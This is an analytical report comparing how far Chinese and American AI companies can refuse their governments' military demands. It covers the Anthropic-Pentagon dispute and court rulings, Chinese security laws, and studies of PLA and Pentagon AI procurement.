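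Journalists also infer intent from evidence that doesn't show it. Defense One's *The big threat left out of Xi's parade* (2025) reported CSET's finding that most of the smaller companies and research institutions selling AI to the PLA were not under American sanctions. It concluded from this that China "is working to trick consumers" abroad into buying products that strengthen its military. But the fact that Washington had not sanctioned these suppliers does not show why Beijing bought from them. The article also compared the companies to Silicon Valley start-ups, which suggests a simpler explanation, that the PLA bought from small companies because they had good technology.

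CNAS thought American officials had at times seemed to treat all Chinese companies as potential accomplices in military-civil fusion. Doing so ignores useful information about each company's intent. Kania told Congress's advisers in 2023 that a number of Chinese technology companies, including start-ups, had made taking part in fusion a core element of their business. These companies have shown their intent, and Washington could restrict them before it restricts companies that have stayed away from the PLA.

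## Whether a company can refuse its government

A company's intentions matter only if it can act on them. Ford argued that Chinese companies cannot refuse their government and that American ones can, and much of the American case depends on that contrast. Testing it means comparing the legal powers of the two governments and then looking at what happened to companies that refused.

### What Chinese law requires

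American officials cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017 more than any other Chinese statute. Article 7 obliges all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law". Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask them for "necessary" help. Its verb, *yaoqiu*, can mean "request" or "require", and English translations differ. Article 8 requires the agencies to act lawfully, respect human rights and protect the legitimate interests of individuals and organisations. Anyone who obstructs intelligence work risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

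Lawyers disagree about whether Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law creates a general duty to obey. In 2018 Huawei gave the US communications regulator a declaration by two partners at Zhong Lun, a large Beijing law firm. They read Article 7 together with the limits in Article 8 and concluded that no Chinese law let the state order Huawei to plant back doors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, replied that legal limits mean little if nobody can enforce them against the security services. Jeremy Daum, who runs the translation site China Law Translate, has argued that foreign critics read too much into the statute. He has also argued that its wording matters less than they suppose, because the authorities can put pressure on a company in other ways.

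These positions can be reconciled because they address different questions. The Zhong Lun lawyers were working for Huawei, but they had a point about the text. Article 7 covers intelligence work, so it does not oblige an AI company to share its technology with the PLA, which Pence said all companies in China must do. Clarke was writing about what officials can do in practice, so no reading of the statute can refute his argument.

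Article 35 of China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate crimes. The agencies must first go through "strict" approval procedures. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan, roughly $70,000. That is trivial for Alibaba or Tencent. If they comply, it is probably because officials can also hold up a licence or open an investigation. Article 35 covers only data, so an agency could use it to demand a chatbot's user records but not to make the developer train a model for the army.

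Under China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, organisations must accept the requisition of civilian resources once the legislature's standing committee decides on mobilisation and the president proclaims it. The state owes compensation for what it requisitions. In a war the PLA could presumably take over a company's data centre this way. In peacetime the law mostly provides for planning and preparation.

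A Chinese company has few ways to contest a government demand. The intelligence law lets anyone report agencies that exceed their powers, but the complaint goes to other officials. Companies can sue over many ordinary administrative decisions, including fines. However, courts cannot hear cases about "acts of state" in defence and foreign affairs, which the Supreme People's Court has interpreted to include general mobilisation. No company is publicly known to have defeated a demand from the intelligence services in a Chinese court.

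### What American law allows

The US government can also compel companies. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make a company accept orders that he considers necessary for national defence and fill them before its other work. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. The Pentagon routinely uses the Act to move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue.

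It is much less clear whether the Act could make an AI lab sell a model without its usual restrictions, and no court has decided the question. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale. A lab could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms, while the government could reply that a policy on targeting has nothing to do with price or delivery.

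Companies have had little success in court against the Defense Production Act. Two manufacturers that the government had compelled to make the herbicide Agent Orange sued to recover what they had paid to settle veterans' claims, and lost in the Supreme Court in 1996. Companies' best-known victory over government control of production came in 1952, when the Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills, but Truman had not relied on the Act.

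Surveillance orders are a more common form of compulsion. American agencies can require communications companies to hand over foreigners' messages, and a company can object before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret. Yahoo objected and lost in 2008, after the government had threatened it with a fine of $250,000 a day. Other companies had more success in ordinary courts. In 2016 Apple refused to write software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in. While that case was pending, a judge in New York sided with Apple over a different phone. Microsoft also defeated a warrant that year for emails it stored in Ireland, but Congress changed the law in 2018 to allow such warrants.

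A supply-chain risk designation excludes a company's products from military systems. It does not force the company to do anything, but the threat of exclusion can put pressure on a supplier to accept the Pentagon's terms. Two statutes allow such a designation, and Hegseth used both against Anthropic. Section 3252, from a law on military procurement, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Section 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

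| Power | Who can challenge it, and where | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law | Anyone may complain to other officials | No publicly known win |
| Data Security Law | A fined company, by administrative appeal or in court | No publicly known win over a security demand |
| National Defence Mobilisation Law | Nobody can contest mobilisation itself in court | None |
| Defense Production Act | The company, in federal court | No clear win against an order |
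| US surveillance orders | The company, in the surveillance court or an ordinary federal court | Yahoo lost; Apple and Microsoft had some success |
| Section 3252 designation | The company, in a federal district court | Anthropic won in August 2026 |
| Section 4713 designation | The company, in the federal appeals court in Washington | Anthropic lost in September 2026 and asked for a rehearing |

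### The limits Anthropic kept

Anthropic limited military use of Claude before its dispute with the Pentagon. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company, national security agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that were looser than those for ordinary customers but still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem at the time. While they were in force, its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

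The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two, which covered AI surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that lawmakers had not written existing law with the first in mind, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the second. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

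Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that the company is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential to it.

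Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, sent Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

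### The Pentagon's case against a supplier's limits

The Pentagon argued that its commanders must be able to rely on a tool for anything the law allows. In a memo of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the company's limits.

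Michael also worried that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. The company also gave the court press reports that it had raised concerns with Palantir about the operation to capture Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to how the military had used Claude in that operation.

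The Pentagon's side can also argue on democratic grounds that voters do not choose who runs Anthropic, a point that researchers at Fudan University acknowledged. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the Pentagon in court, wrote that an important supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

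Anthropic also accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and it repeatedly offered to help move the military to another supplier. It gave evidence that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts and could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. The two limits were contract terms with no technical enforcement. A new version of Claude has to replace the old one entirely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before using it.

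The Pentagon had good reason to choose another supplier if it could not accept these limits, and even Lin wrote that it was free to do so. The lawsuits were about whether it could also stop its contractors from using Claude in military work, and whether it did this to protect its systems or to punish the company.

### Two courts and two designations

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress requires challenges under the 2018 law to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington. In California, Judge Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the designation made under the 2018 law. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during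 a war.

On 27 August Lin set aside the designation under Section 3252. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to models in use, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It relied instead on its distrust of the company. Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and that they had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to stop defence contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

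She thought the government's conduct, including Michael's email, showed that it did not really fear sabotage. The government was still working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, and news reports in April said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The court relied on the fact that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The best-documented example is weak evidence about the military's version because it involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Lin also found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

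The majority's argument about future models was stronger. The Pentagon will want new versions of Claude, and Anthropic will decide how to train each one. Testing could reveal some unwanted restrictions but could not prove that none existed. The judges also thought a complete break was reasonable because examining every contractor's use of Claude would be slow and expensive.

The majority upheld the designation, holding that a supplier can be a supply-chain risk without meaning any harm. The definition, it said, depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). American officials use much the same reasoning about Chinese companies when they judge them by capability alone. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, objected that the ruling turns a protection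 against foreign espionage into a potential means of coercing suppliers.

In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read the law as covering deceptive and subversive acts. Bot Mutiny quotes her warning that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to agree to Hegseth's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

The rulings are partly compatible because the statutes differ. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of Section 3252, which requires an adversary. But Lin concluded that the Pentagon was retaliating against speech, whereas the appeals court concluded that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term. Both views allow an American company to refuse its government. Lin's also preserves the company's right to complain about the government, but under the appeals court's view, the refusal itself may be enough to get its product excluded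 from other companies' military work.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had apparently not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

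As of early December 2026, no reported decision has changed the effect of the two rulings. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider ban on business with defence contractors. The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic's August win therefore supports Ford's contrast less strongly than it first appeared to.

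The cost of refusal is also uncertain. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. The government replied that the company's valuation had risen. Lin attributed the limited damage to her order, which had blocked most of the measures since March.

### Google and Project Maven

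Google had refused the Pentagon eight years earlier, with much milder consequences. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. When Google's part in it became public in March 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and some resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

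Google worked to the end of its contract and declined another, as any supplier may. It did not defy an order. Some officials and members of Congress criticised the company, but the Pentagon did not blacklist it. Other firms took over the work, and Palantir later became the best known of them.

Google's withdrawal also shows that staff pressure can change what American companies do, which is a reason to doubt that the Pentagon set Google's aims in 2018. It is weak evidence about Google today, because the company dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025 and has since agreed to supply AI for classified work. The two episodes alone do not show that refusal now has worse consequences for American companies in general, because the administrations were different and Anthropic's technology was already part of military operations.

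### Refusal, delay and punishment in China

Chinese companies have also resisted officials, sometimes in public. In January 2015 a Chinese market regulator published a report accusing Alibaba of failing to deal with counterfeit goods. Alibaba's shopping site Taobao accused a named official of misconduct and said it would file a formal complaint. Within days the regulator took the report down and said it had no legal force. The regulator's head also met Jack Ma to make peace.

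Quiet non-compliance was probably more common than open refusal. Beijing's city government ordered microblogging services to verify their users' identities by March 2012. Sina, which owned the largest service, Weibo, admitted in its American securities filings that it had not verified all of its users and might face penalties. It disclosed this because it had sold shares in New York and had to warn investors about its legal risks. A company without foreign shareholders would have had little reason to do so. Didi's printouts were another case of partial compliance.

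Other companies were punished for acting without official approval. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used software program, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. The industry ministry imposed a mild penalty, suspending its cybersecurity partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw. The episode suggests that Alibaba did not automatically give the government every software flaw it found, but it does not disprove the White House's later claim that employees had passed such flaws to the PLA.

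Didi's penalty was far heavier. It sold shares in New York in June 2021, reportedly after regulators had urged it to wait. Within days, the regulators opened a cybersecurity review and had its app removed from Chinese app stores. Didi left the New York exchange a year later and paid a fine of about $1.2 billion.

The best-known punishment followed a speech by Jack Ma, the founder of the financial company Ant Group. Ant was about to sell roughly $34 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which would have been the largest share sale in history. On 24 October 2020, Ma told an audience that included senior officials that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop" mentality and that regulators were stifling innovation. Regulators summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale the next day, two days before trading was due to begin.

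The regulators also had ordinary reasons to act. Ant arranged a very large volume of consumer loans but kept only about 2 percent of them on its books, which left banks with most of the risk. But the regulators knew this when they approved the share sale, so the timing of their intervention is strong evidence that the speech mattered. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, and the company paid a fine of nearly $1 billion that July. Neither he nor Ant publicly challenged the government in court.

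Ant is good evidence of what can happen to a Chinese company after open defiance, but Ma had criticised policy in public and had not refused an order. These cases show that companies bargain with regulators over data, fees and share sales, but none involves a known demand from the PLA or the intelligence services. The same companies may have less room to bargain over a military request, which officials would probably consider more important.

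### Why silence proves little

No Chinese company is known to have refused a military or intelligence request, but that is not strong evidence that companies always comply, because a refusal would seldom become public. The intelligence law requires people to keep secret what they know about intelligence work, and the press cannot report freely on the security services. A founder who turned down the PLA would gain nothing by announcing it, and the official whose request failed would not want it known.

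The lack of publicly known refusals is only weak evidence that Chinese companies never refuse such requests. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that they refused 20 a year and each refusal had a 1 percent chance of becoming public. After five years, the chance that outsiders had heard of none of the 100 refusals would be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. If companies never refused, the chance of hearing of none would be 100 percent. Five years of silence would therefore favour the view that they never refuse by less than three to one. An analyst who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should still put the chance that companies were refusing regularly at about one in four.

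American secrecy creates a smaller version of the same problem. The public learned only in 2013 that Yahoo was the company in the 2008 surveillance case, and the government unsealed most of the papers in 2014. An American AI lab could be fighting a secret order today without anyone outside knowing. But the Anthropic dispute produced hundreds of pages of emails, memos and sworn statements within months because the company could sue and the government had to explain itself to a judge. China has no comparable public record of a company contesting a security demand.

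The comparison supports a narrower version of Ford's claim. The US government can also compel companies, and after the September ruling it can exclude a supplier from military work for insisting on its own terms. Chinese commentators were right to see coercion in the dispute. But Anthropic kept its limits, stayed in business and got a court to block the broadest measures against it. A Chinese AI company that publicly refused the PLA could not realistically expect a court to help, and Ma's experience suggests that it could lose far more than the PLA's business.

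None of this shows how often either government uses its powers on AI companies. The best evidence on China would be leaked files, or accounts from former employees that others could check, showing what the security services asked of particular companies and how each replied. A few documented refusals that went unpunished would seriously weaken Ford's argument, while a consistent record of companies objecting and then complying would strengthen it.

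Counts of government requests would help too. Large American technology companies publish them for national security orders, but only in broad ranges and after a delay. The leading Chinese AI companies publish nothing comparable about requests from Chinese agencies. The most informative American test would be for the government to try to use the Defense Production Act against a lab that had refused. Hegseth raised that possibility in February but then excluded Anthropic instead, so no judge has had to decide whether the government can make an AI company supply a model on terms it rejects.

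## How much AI companies supply to the two militaries

Many AI companies sell to a military, and companies seldom refuse one publicly. Supply is the easiest of the four claims to check because the PLA and the Pentagon both publish some of their contracts. These are a good guide to who won the work, but they show much less about what else the seller and the government exchange.

### Who sells AI to the PLA

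The largest public study of the PLA's AI purchases is *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of CSET. It covers 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024. To find them, the researchers searched PLA procurement documents for a long list of Chinese keywords, then used a second keyword filter and one of OpenAI's language models to judge whether each contract concerned AI. A person decided when the two methods disagreed.

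Their broad definition of AI covers software such as decision-making tools, hardware that may carry or run AI, and the collection and labelling of data. Drones and virtual-reality training systems can count, but medical equipment does not. A company in the data may therefore never have trained an AI model.

Of the 3,789 organisations that bid, 1,560 won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 that won at least two, and credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent if the subsidiary's website named one. They sorted the 338 by what each organisation reports about itself. A "nontraditional vendor" is a company that reports no state ownership.

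| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average disclosed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

(The first two figures for state-owned enterprises follow from the study's other totals.)

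McFaul and colleagues report that the nontraditional vendors won nearly half of these contracts but only about 26 percent of the disclosed money, while state-owned enterprises won about 63 percent of it. Someone who looks only at the number of contracts will therefore conclude that the PLA now buys its AI mainly from commercial firms, even though the spending indicates that it still relies on the state defence industry. Eleven of the fifteen organisations with the most contracts were state-owned enterprises or research institutions tied to the defence sector, and the electronics group CETC alone won 90.

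The "Seven Sons of National Defence", universities that the industry ministry oversees and that work closely with the PLA, won 114 contracts. Civilian universities also won contracts, including 15 for Shanghai Jiao Tong and seven for Tsinghua. One of Tsinghua's was for software that generates virtual targets for drones. Tsinghua owns 3.5 percent of the AI developer Zhipu, but Tsinghua's contracts do not make Zhipu a military supplier.

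The study is weaker evidence about how independent the nontraditional vendors are. Sichuan Tengden, which won six contracts, counts as nontraditional because it does not report state ownership, but its founder came from a state-owned aircraft design institute, and the governments of Fujian and Guangxi invested heavily in it. It sold the PLA's Rocket Force a combat drone that has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues accept that many of the nontraditional vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

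### Whether the best-known developers are among the sellers

McFaul and colleagues do not discuss DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu or Tencent as vendors. The closest they come to a well-known model developer is iFlytek Digital, which won 20 contracts, more than any other nontraditional vendor, including one for a speech-processing and translation system and another for a decision-support tool. Until 2021, the company was a subsidiary of iFlytek, the voice-technology member of China's "national team" in AI. iFlytek then reportedly sold its shares, but the new ownership ultimately benefited iFlytek executives.

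The four larger companies may still have sold to the PLA. iFlytek Digital was the only nontraditional vendor with 20 or more contracts, so any of the four that appears in the data won fewer than 20. The study did not classify the more than 1,200 organisations that won only one contract. A large developer could also have sold through a reseller, and the notice would then list only the reseller.

Most of the nontraditional vendors are small. Two-thirds were founded after 2010, and 208 of the 243 have less than $10 million in registered capital, the sum that shareholders have committed to invest. The PLA may prefer such firms because they specialise in what it needs, or it may use them because larger companies with foreign customers avoid open military work. The notices fit either explanation. They end in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek became famous, so they don't show how the PLA has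 used DeepSeek's models since.

### What the missing contracts could change

The study contains no classified contracts, so it almost certainly understates how much AI the PLA buys. The 2,090 notices that included a price add up to $535.5 million over two years, while China's military budget is several hundred billion dollars a year. Purchases do seem to be growing. The PLA published 1,039 of these notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of about 20 percent. (The study puts it at 16 percent, which does not match its own counts.)

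Secret contracts could also change the balance between state-owned and other suppliers, but it is hard to know in which direction. State-owned enterprises are still protected in major weapons systems, so they may win an even larger share of secret work. But McFaul and colleagues point out that a company that does well on a public contract can get access to invitation-only ones, so some commercial firms may do most of their military business through contracts that are not public.

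Secret contracts could make nontraditional vendors' actual share higher or lower than the 26 percent in the disclosed data. For example, if secret AI contracts were worth as much as the disclosed contracts in the table, and these vendors won 10 percent of the secret money, their share of the total would fall to 18 percent. If they won half of it, their share would rise to 38 percent. A single large secret contract for cloud computing could be worth more than all the disclosed contracts these vendors won.

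*China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), a CSET study by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, covers an earlier stage of the process. It draws on thousands of requests for proposals, in which the PLA describes what it wants to buy, from the same two years. The requests included facial and gait recognition, tools for recovering deleted data, and technology for making and detecting deepfakes. Most had small budgets and short timelines, often three to six months. The PLA was also surprisingly specific about sensitive needs. CSET thinks it was probably trying to reach commercial vendors outside the traditional defence industry.

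These requests strongly suggest that the PLA wants more from commercial companies. Because a request comes before any company has agreed to anything, it is poor evidence of how companies responded.

In April 2026 two of the researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, went further, reporting in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that the PLA is deploying models from China's leading commercial labs. They were arguing for tighter controls on chip exports, which a House committee was preparing to discuss. If they are right, the leading labs matter more to the PLA than the 2025 study suggested. But the PLA could deploy these labs' models without being a customer, since several of the labs publish their models for anyone to download.

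### What the Pentagon has paid

The Department of Defense initially obligated about $2 million under each of the four American awards of summer 2025, or 1 percent of the $200 million ceiling. By the end of March 2026, HigherGov's listed potential value for OpenAI's agreement had risen by one dollar, to $1,999,999. HigherGov also lists a potential value of about $2 million for Anthropic's agreement, in a record last updated in August 2025. Both records may be missing later amendments, but no public record shows either company receiving anything close to $200 million.

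Even the research arm of Congress has confused the contracts' maximum value with the amount the Pentagon committed. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) first describes the contracts as worth "up to" $200 million, but later drops that qualifier and compares "the $200 million awarded" with Anthropic's revenue.

Federal AI contracts now commonly allow agencies to spend far more than they have committed. Brookings, a Washington think tank, found that the money agencies had obligated rose from $261 million in its 2022 review to $675 million in its 2024 review. The contracts' combined ceiling, the most that agencies could spend under them, rose from $355 million to $4.6 billion.

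The labs also have military business outside the July awards. In October 2025, U.S. Cyber Command, which runs the Pentagon's cyber operations, gave OpenAI a one-year contract for "AI platform training". HigherGov lists it at $3.5 million, all of it obligated. The journalist Jack Poulson pointed out in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that almost nobody had written about the contract, although it was worth 75 percent more than the Pentagon had obligated under the "$200 million" award.

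Part of the reason is that both contracts were other transaction agreements, which, according to Poulson, agencies do not have to disclose on USAspending.gov, the government's main public spending database. The only Anthropic contract that the Congressional Research Service found there was an $18,960 award from the State Department. The database therefore showed little of Anthropic's work for the government, at a time when national security agencies were using Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning.

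The Pentagon also gets commercial models through other companies. In announcing the July awards, CDAO listed an Army service powered by the company Ask Sage and data platforms such as the Maven Smart System, which Palantir runs. A lab may earn money whenever soldiers use its model through one of these systems, but the award notices do not include the amount. China's records have a similar gap, because a PLA notice lists the winning bidder but not the companies whose products it installs.

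### The 2026 agreements for classified networks

The agreements that the Pentagon announced on 1 May 2026 probably matter more than the July awards, and the public knows even less about their cost. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies:

- SpaceX, which now includes xAI
- OpenAI
- Google
- Nvidia
- Reflection
- Microsoft
- Amazon Web Services
- Oracle

The Congressional Research Service also counts eight companies and confirms that Anthropic was not among them. Of the eight, only OpenAI, Google and xAI had also won the 2025 awards. Several of the others were included largely for their infrastructure. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run cloud services, and Nvidia is best known for its chips.

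The companies will provide their technology on networks at Impact Level 6, for information classified as secret, and Impact Level 7, for more sensitive material. The Pentagon said the agreements are for "lawful operational use", but it published no prices, durations or other contract terms.

Some of these eight relationships predate the announcement. OpenAI and xAI had already made deals for classified use earlier in the year, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* describes. Google reached its agreement only days before the announcement, and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that its terms were more permissive than OpenAI's. Two labs on the same list may therefore have accepted quite different limits on what the military can do with their models.

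Members of Congress have had trouble finding out what those limits are. In July 2026 the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published a letter complaining that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails". Warren is a Democrat and a frequent critic of the administration, but the Pentagon's announcement supports her complaint, because the only guardrail it contains is the word "lawful".

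### Why a small contract can still be important

Anthropic's award helps show how much a lab depends on the Pentagon's money. Anthropic described it as a two-year agreement, so if the Pentagon had spent the whole $200 million evenly, it would have paid $25 million a quarter. Fortune reported in November 2026, citing a securities filing, that Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion a year later.

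| What the Pentagon spends over two years | Per quarter | Share of revenue, third quarter of 2025 | Share of revenue, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full $200 million ceiling | $25 million | 1.8% | 0.15% |
| The $2 million it first obligated | $250,000 | 0.018% | 0.0015% |

The last column is hypothetical, because by then the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems. The Pentagon's notice gave a completion date of July 2026. If the Pentagon had spent the full ceiling in one year, the percentages in the first row would double, but it would still have provided less than 4 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the 2025 quarter.

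The sums are tiny for the Pentagon too. Its annual budget is roughly a trillion dollars, according to Breaking Defense, so the four ceilings together come to less than 0.1 percent of one year's spending.

The price of a model is a bad measure of how much the military needs it. Investors and commercial customers pay most of the cost of developing a frontier model, so the Pentagon can use it for a small fraction of that cost. By contrast, the government pays for nearly all of a fighter jet's development, so the size of the contract roughly matches the size of the effort.

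A better measure is what the military would lose if the supplier left. Until shortly before the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026, Claude was the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*, so staff who handled classified material had no equivalent to switch to. Anthropic also said Claude was reportedly the Pentagon's most widely used frontier model, a claim the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) repeats without confirming. The company had an interest in saying so, but President Trump gave the Pentagon six months to stop using its products, which suggests the military could not easily do without them.

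The Department of War says that more than 1.3 million of its personnel used GenAI.mil in the platform's first five months, writing tens of millions of prompts and deploying hundreds of thousands of software agents. These figures come from an announcement promoting the platform, and a person who tried it once would count as a user. They are still large enough to show that the military's use of commercial AI has gone well beyond a few prototypes.

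A company has bargaining power when the military badly needs a contract that brings in little of the company's revenue. The Pentagon provided less than 2 percent of Anthropic's revenue, so Anthropic could afford to lose the contract and the money gave the Pentagon little influence over it. That may be why Hegseth threatened to use other government powers against Anthropic when it refused his terms.

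The government has much more influence over AI companies as a regulator than as a customer. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using two of its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, according to the Congressional Research Service, and restored them after the department lifted the controls on 30 June. The department could have given the same order to a company that had never sold anything to the military.

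Some of the PLA's small suppliers may be in a weaker position than Anthropic. A contract worth $170,000, the average for a nontraditional vendor, would make no difference to Alibaba but could keep a start-up in business. McFaul and colleagues add that registered military suppliers can get subsidies and a better reputation, and that the contracts the PLA awards without open competition can be more profitable than civilian sales. A company that depends on such work has a strong reason to develop whatever the PLA asks for, so the PLA could end up directing what the company develops as well as buying from it.

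The study does not report how much of each vendor's revenue comes from the PLA, so it cannot show how often this happens. At least one vendor, Chengdu JOUAV Automation, has plenty of other business. It won 12 contracts, mostly related to drones, and says it has sold products to customers in 40 countries.

### Using a model without buying it

A military can also use an open-weight model without dealing with its developer. The developer receives no payment and usually cannot see what the military does with the model.

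Reuters reported in November 2024 that a group including researchers from the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research institution, had adapted an early version of Llama, the open-weight model from the American company Meta. They trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue and called the result ChatBIT. They wanted it to help gather and process intelligence and to answer questions for people making operational decisions.

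Meta's terms prohibited military use of its Llama models, and the company said any use by the PLA was unauthorised. It could do little to enforce those terms against researchers in Beijing who already had a copy. A few days later, Meta announced that it would allow American national security agencies and defence contractors to use Llama.

ChatBIT is therefore evidence of what PLA researchers wanted and could obtain, but not evidence that Meta helped them. It is also limited evidence of military use, because the researchers described the tool in an academic paper, which does not show that any unit adopted it.

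The same caution applies to the PLA tenders that mention DeepSeek. In October 2025 the Jamestown Foundation reported that dozens of procurement documents over the previous six months had called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Reuters counted about a dozen tenders from PLA-affiliated organisations that year, according to Taiwan News. The State Department official who accused DeepSeek of helping the PLA had cited more than 150 references in procurement records. These counts do not necessarily conflict, since one tender can contain several references and the official's count included the defence industry. Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen, and DeepSeek did not answer its questions, according to The Jerusalem Post.

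Taiwan News reported that China has been using DeepSeek to develop autonomous weapons, including packs of robot dogs and swarms of drones that track targets. But some of the evidence consists of patents and tenders, which describe what an organisation has designed or hopes to buy and do not establish that anyone has built the weapons or that they work.

They establish even less about DeepSeek's role. Suppose a PLA unit issues a tender for a system to summarise intelligence reports, and the tender specifies a DeepSeek model. A defence company wins the contract, downloads the model, installs it on a server at the base and collects the payment. DeepSeek has sold nothing and may not know that the project exists. Many of the purchases plausibly worked this way, because Jamestown found that defence companies were winning contracts to develop AI tools for the armed forces.

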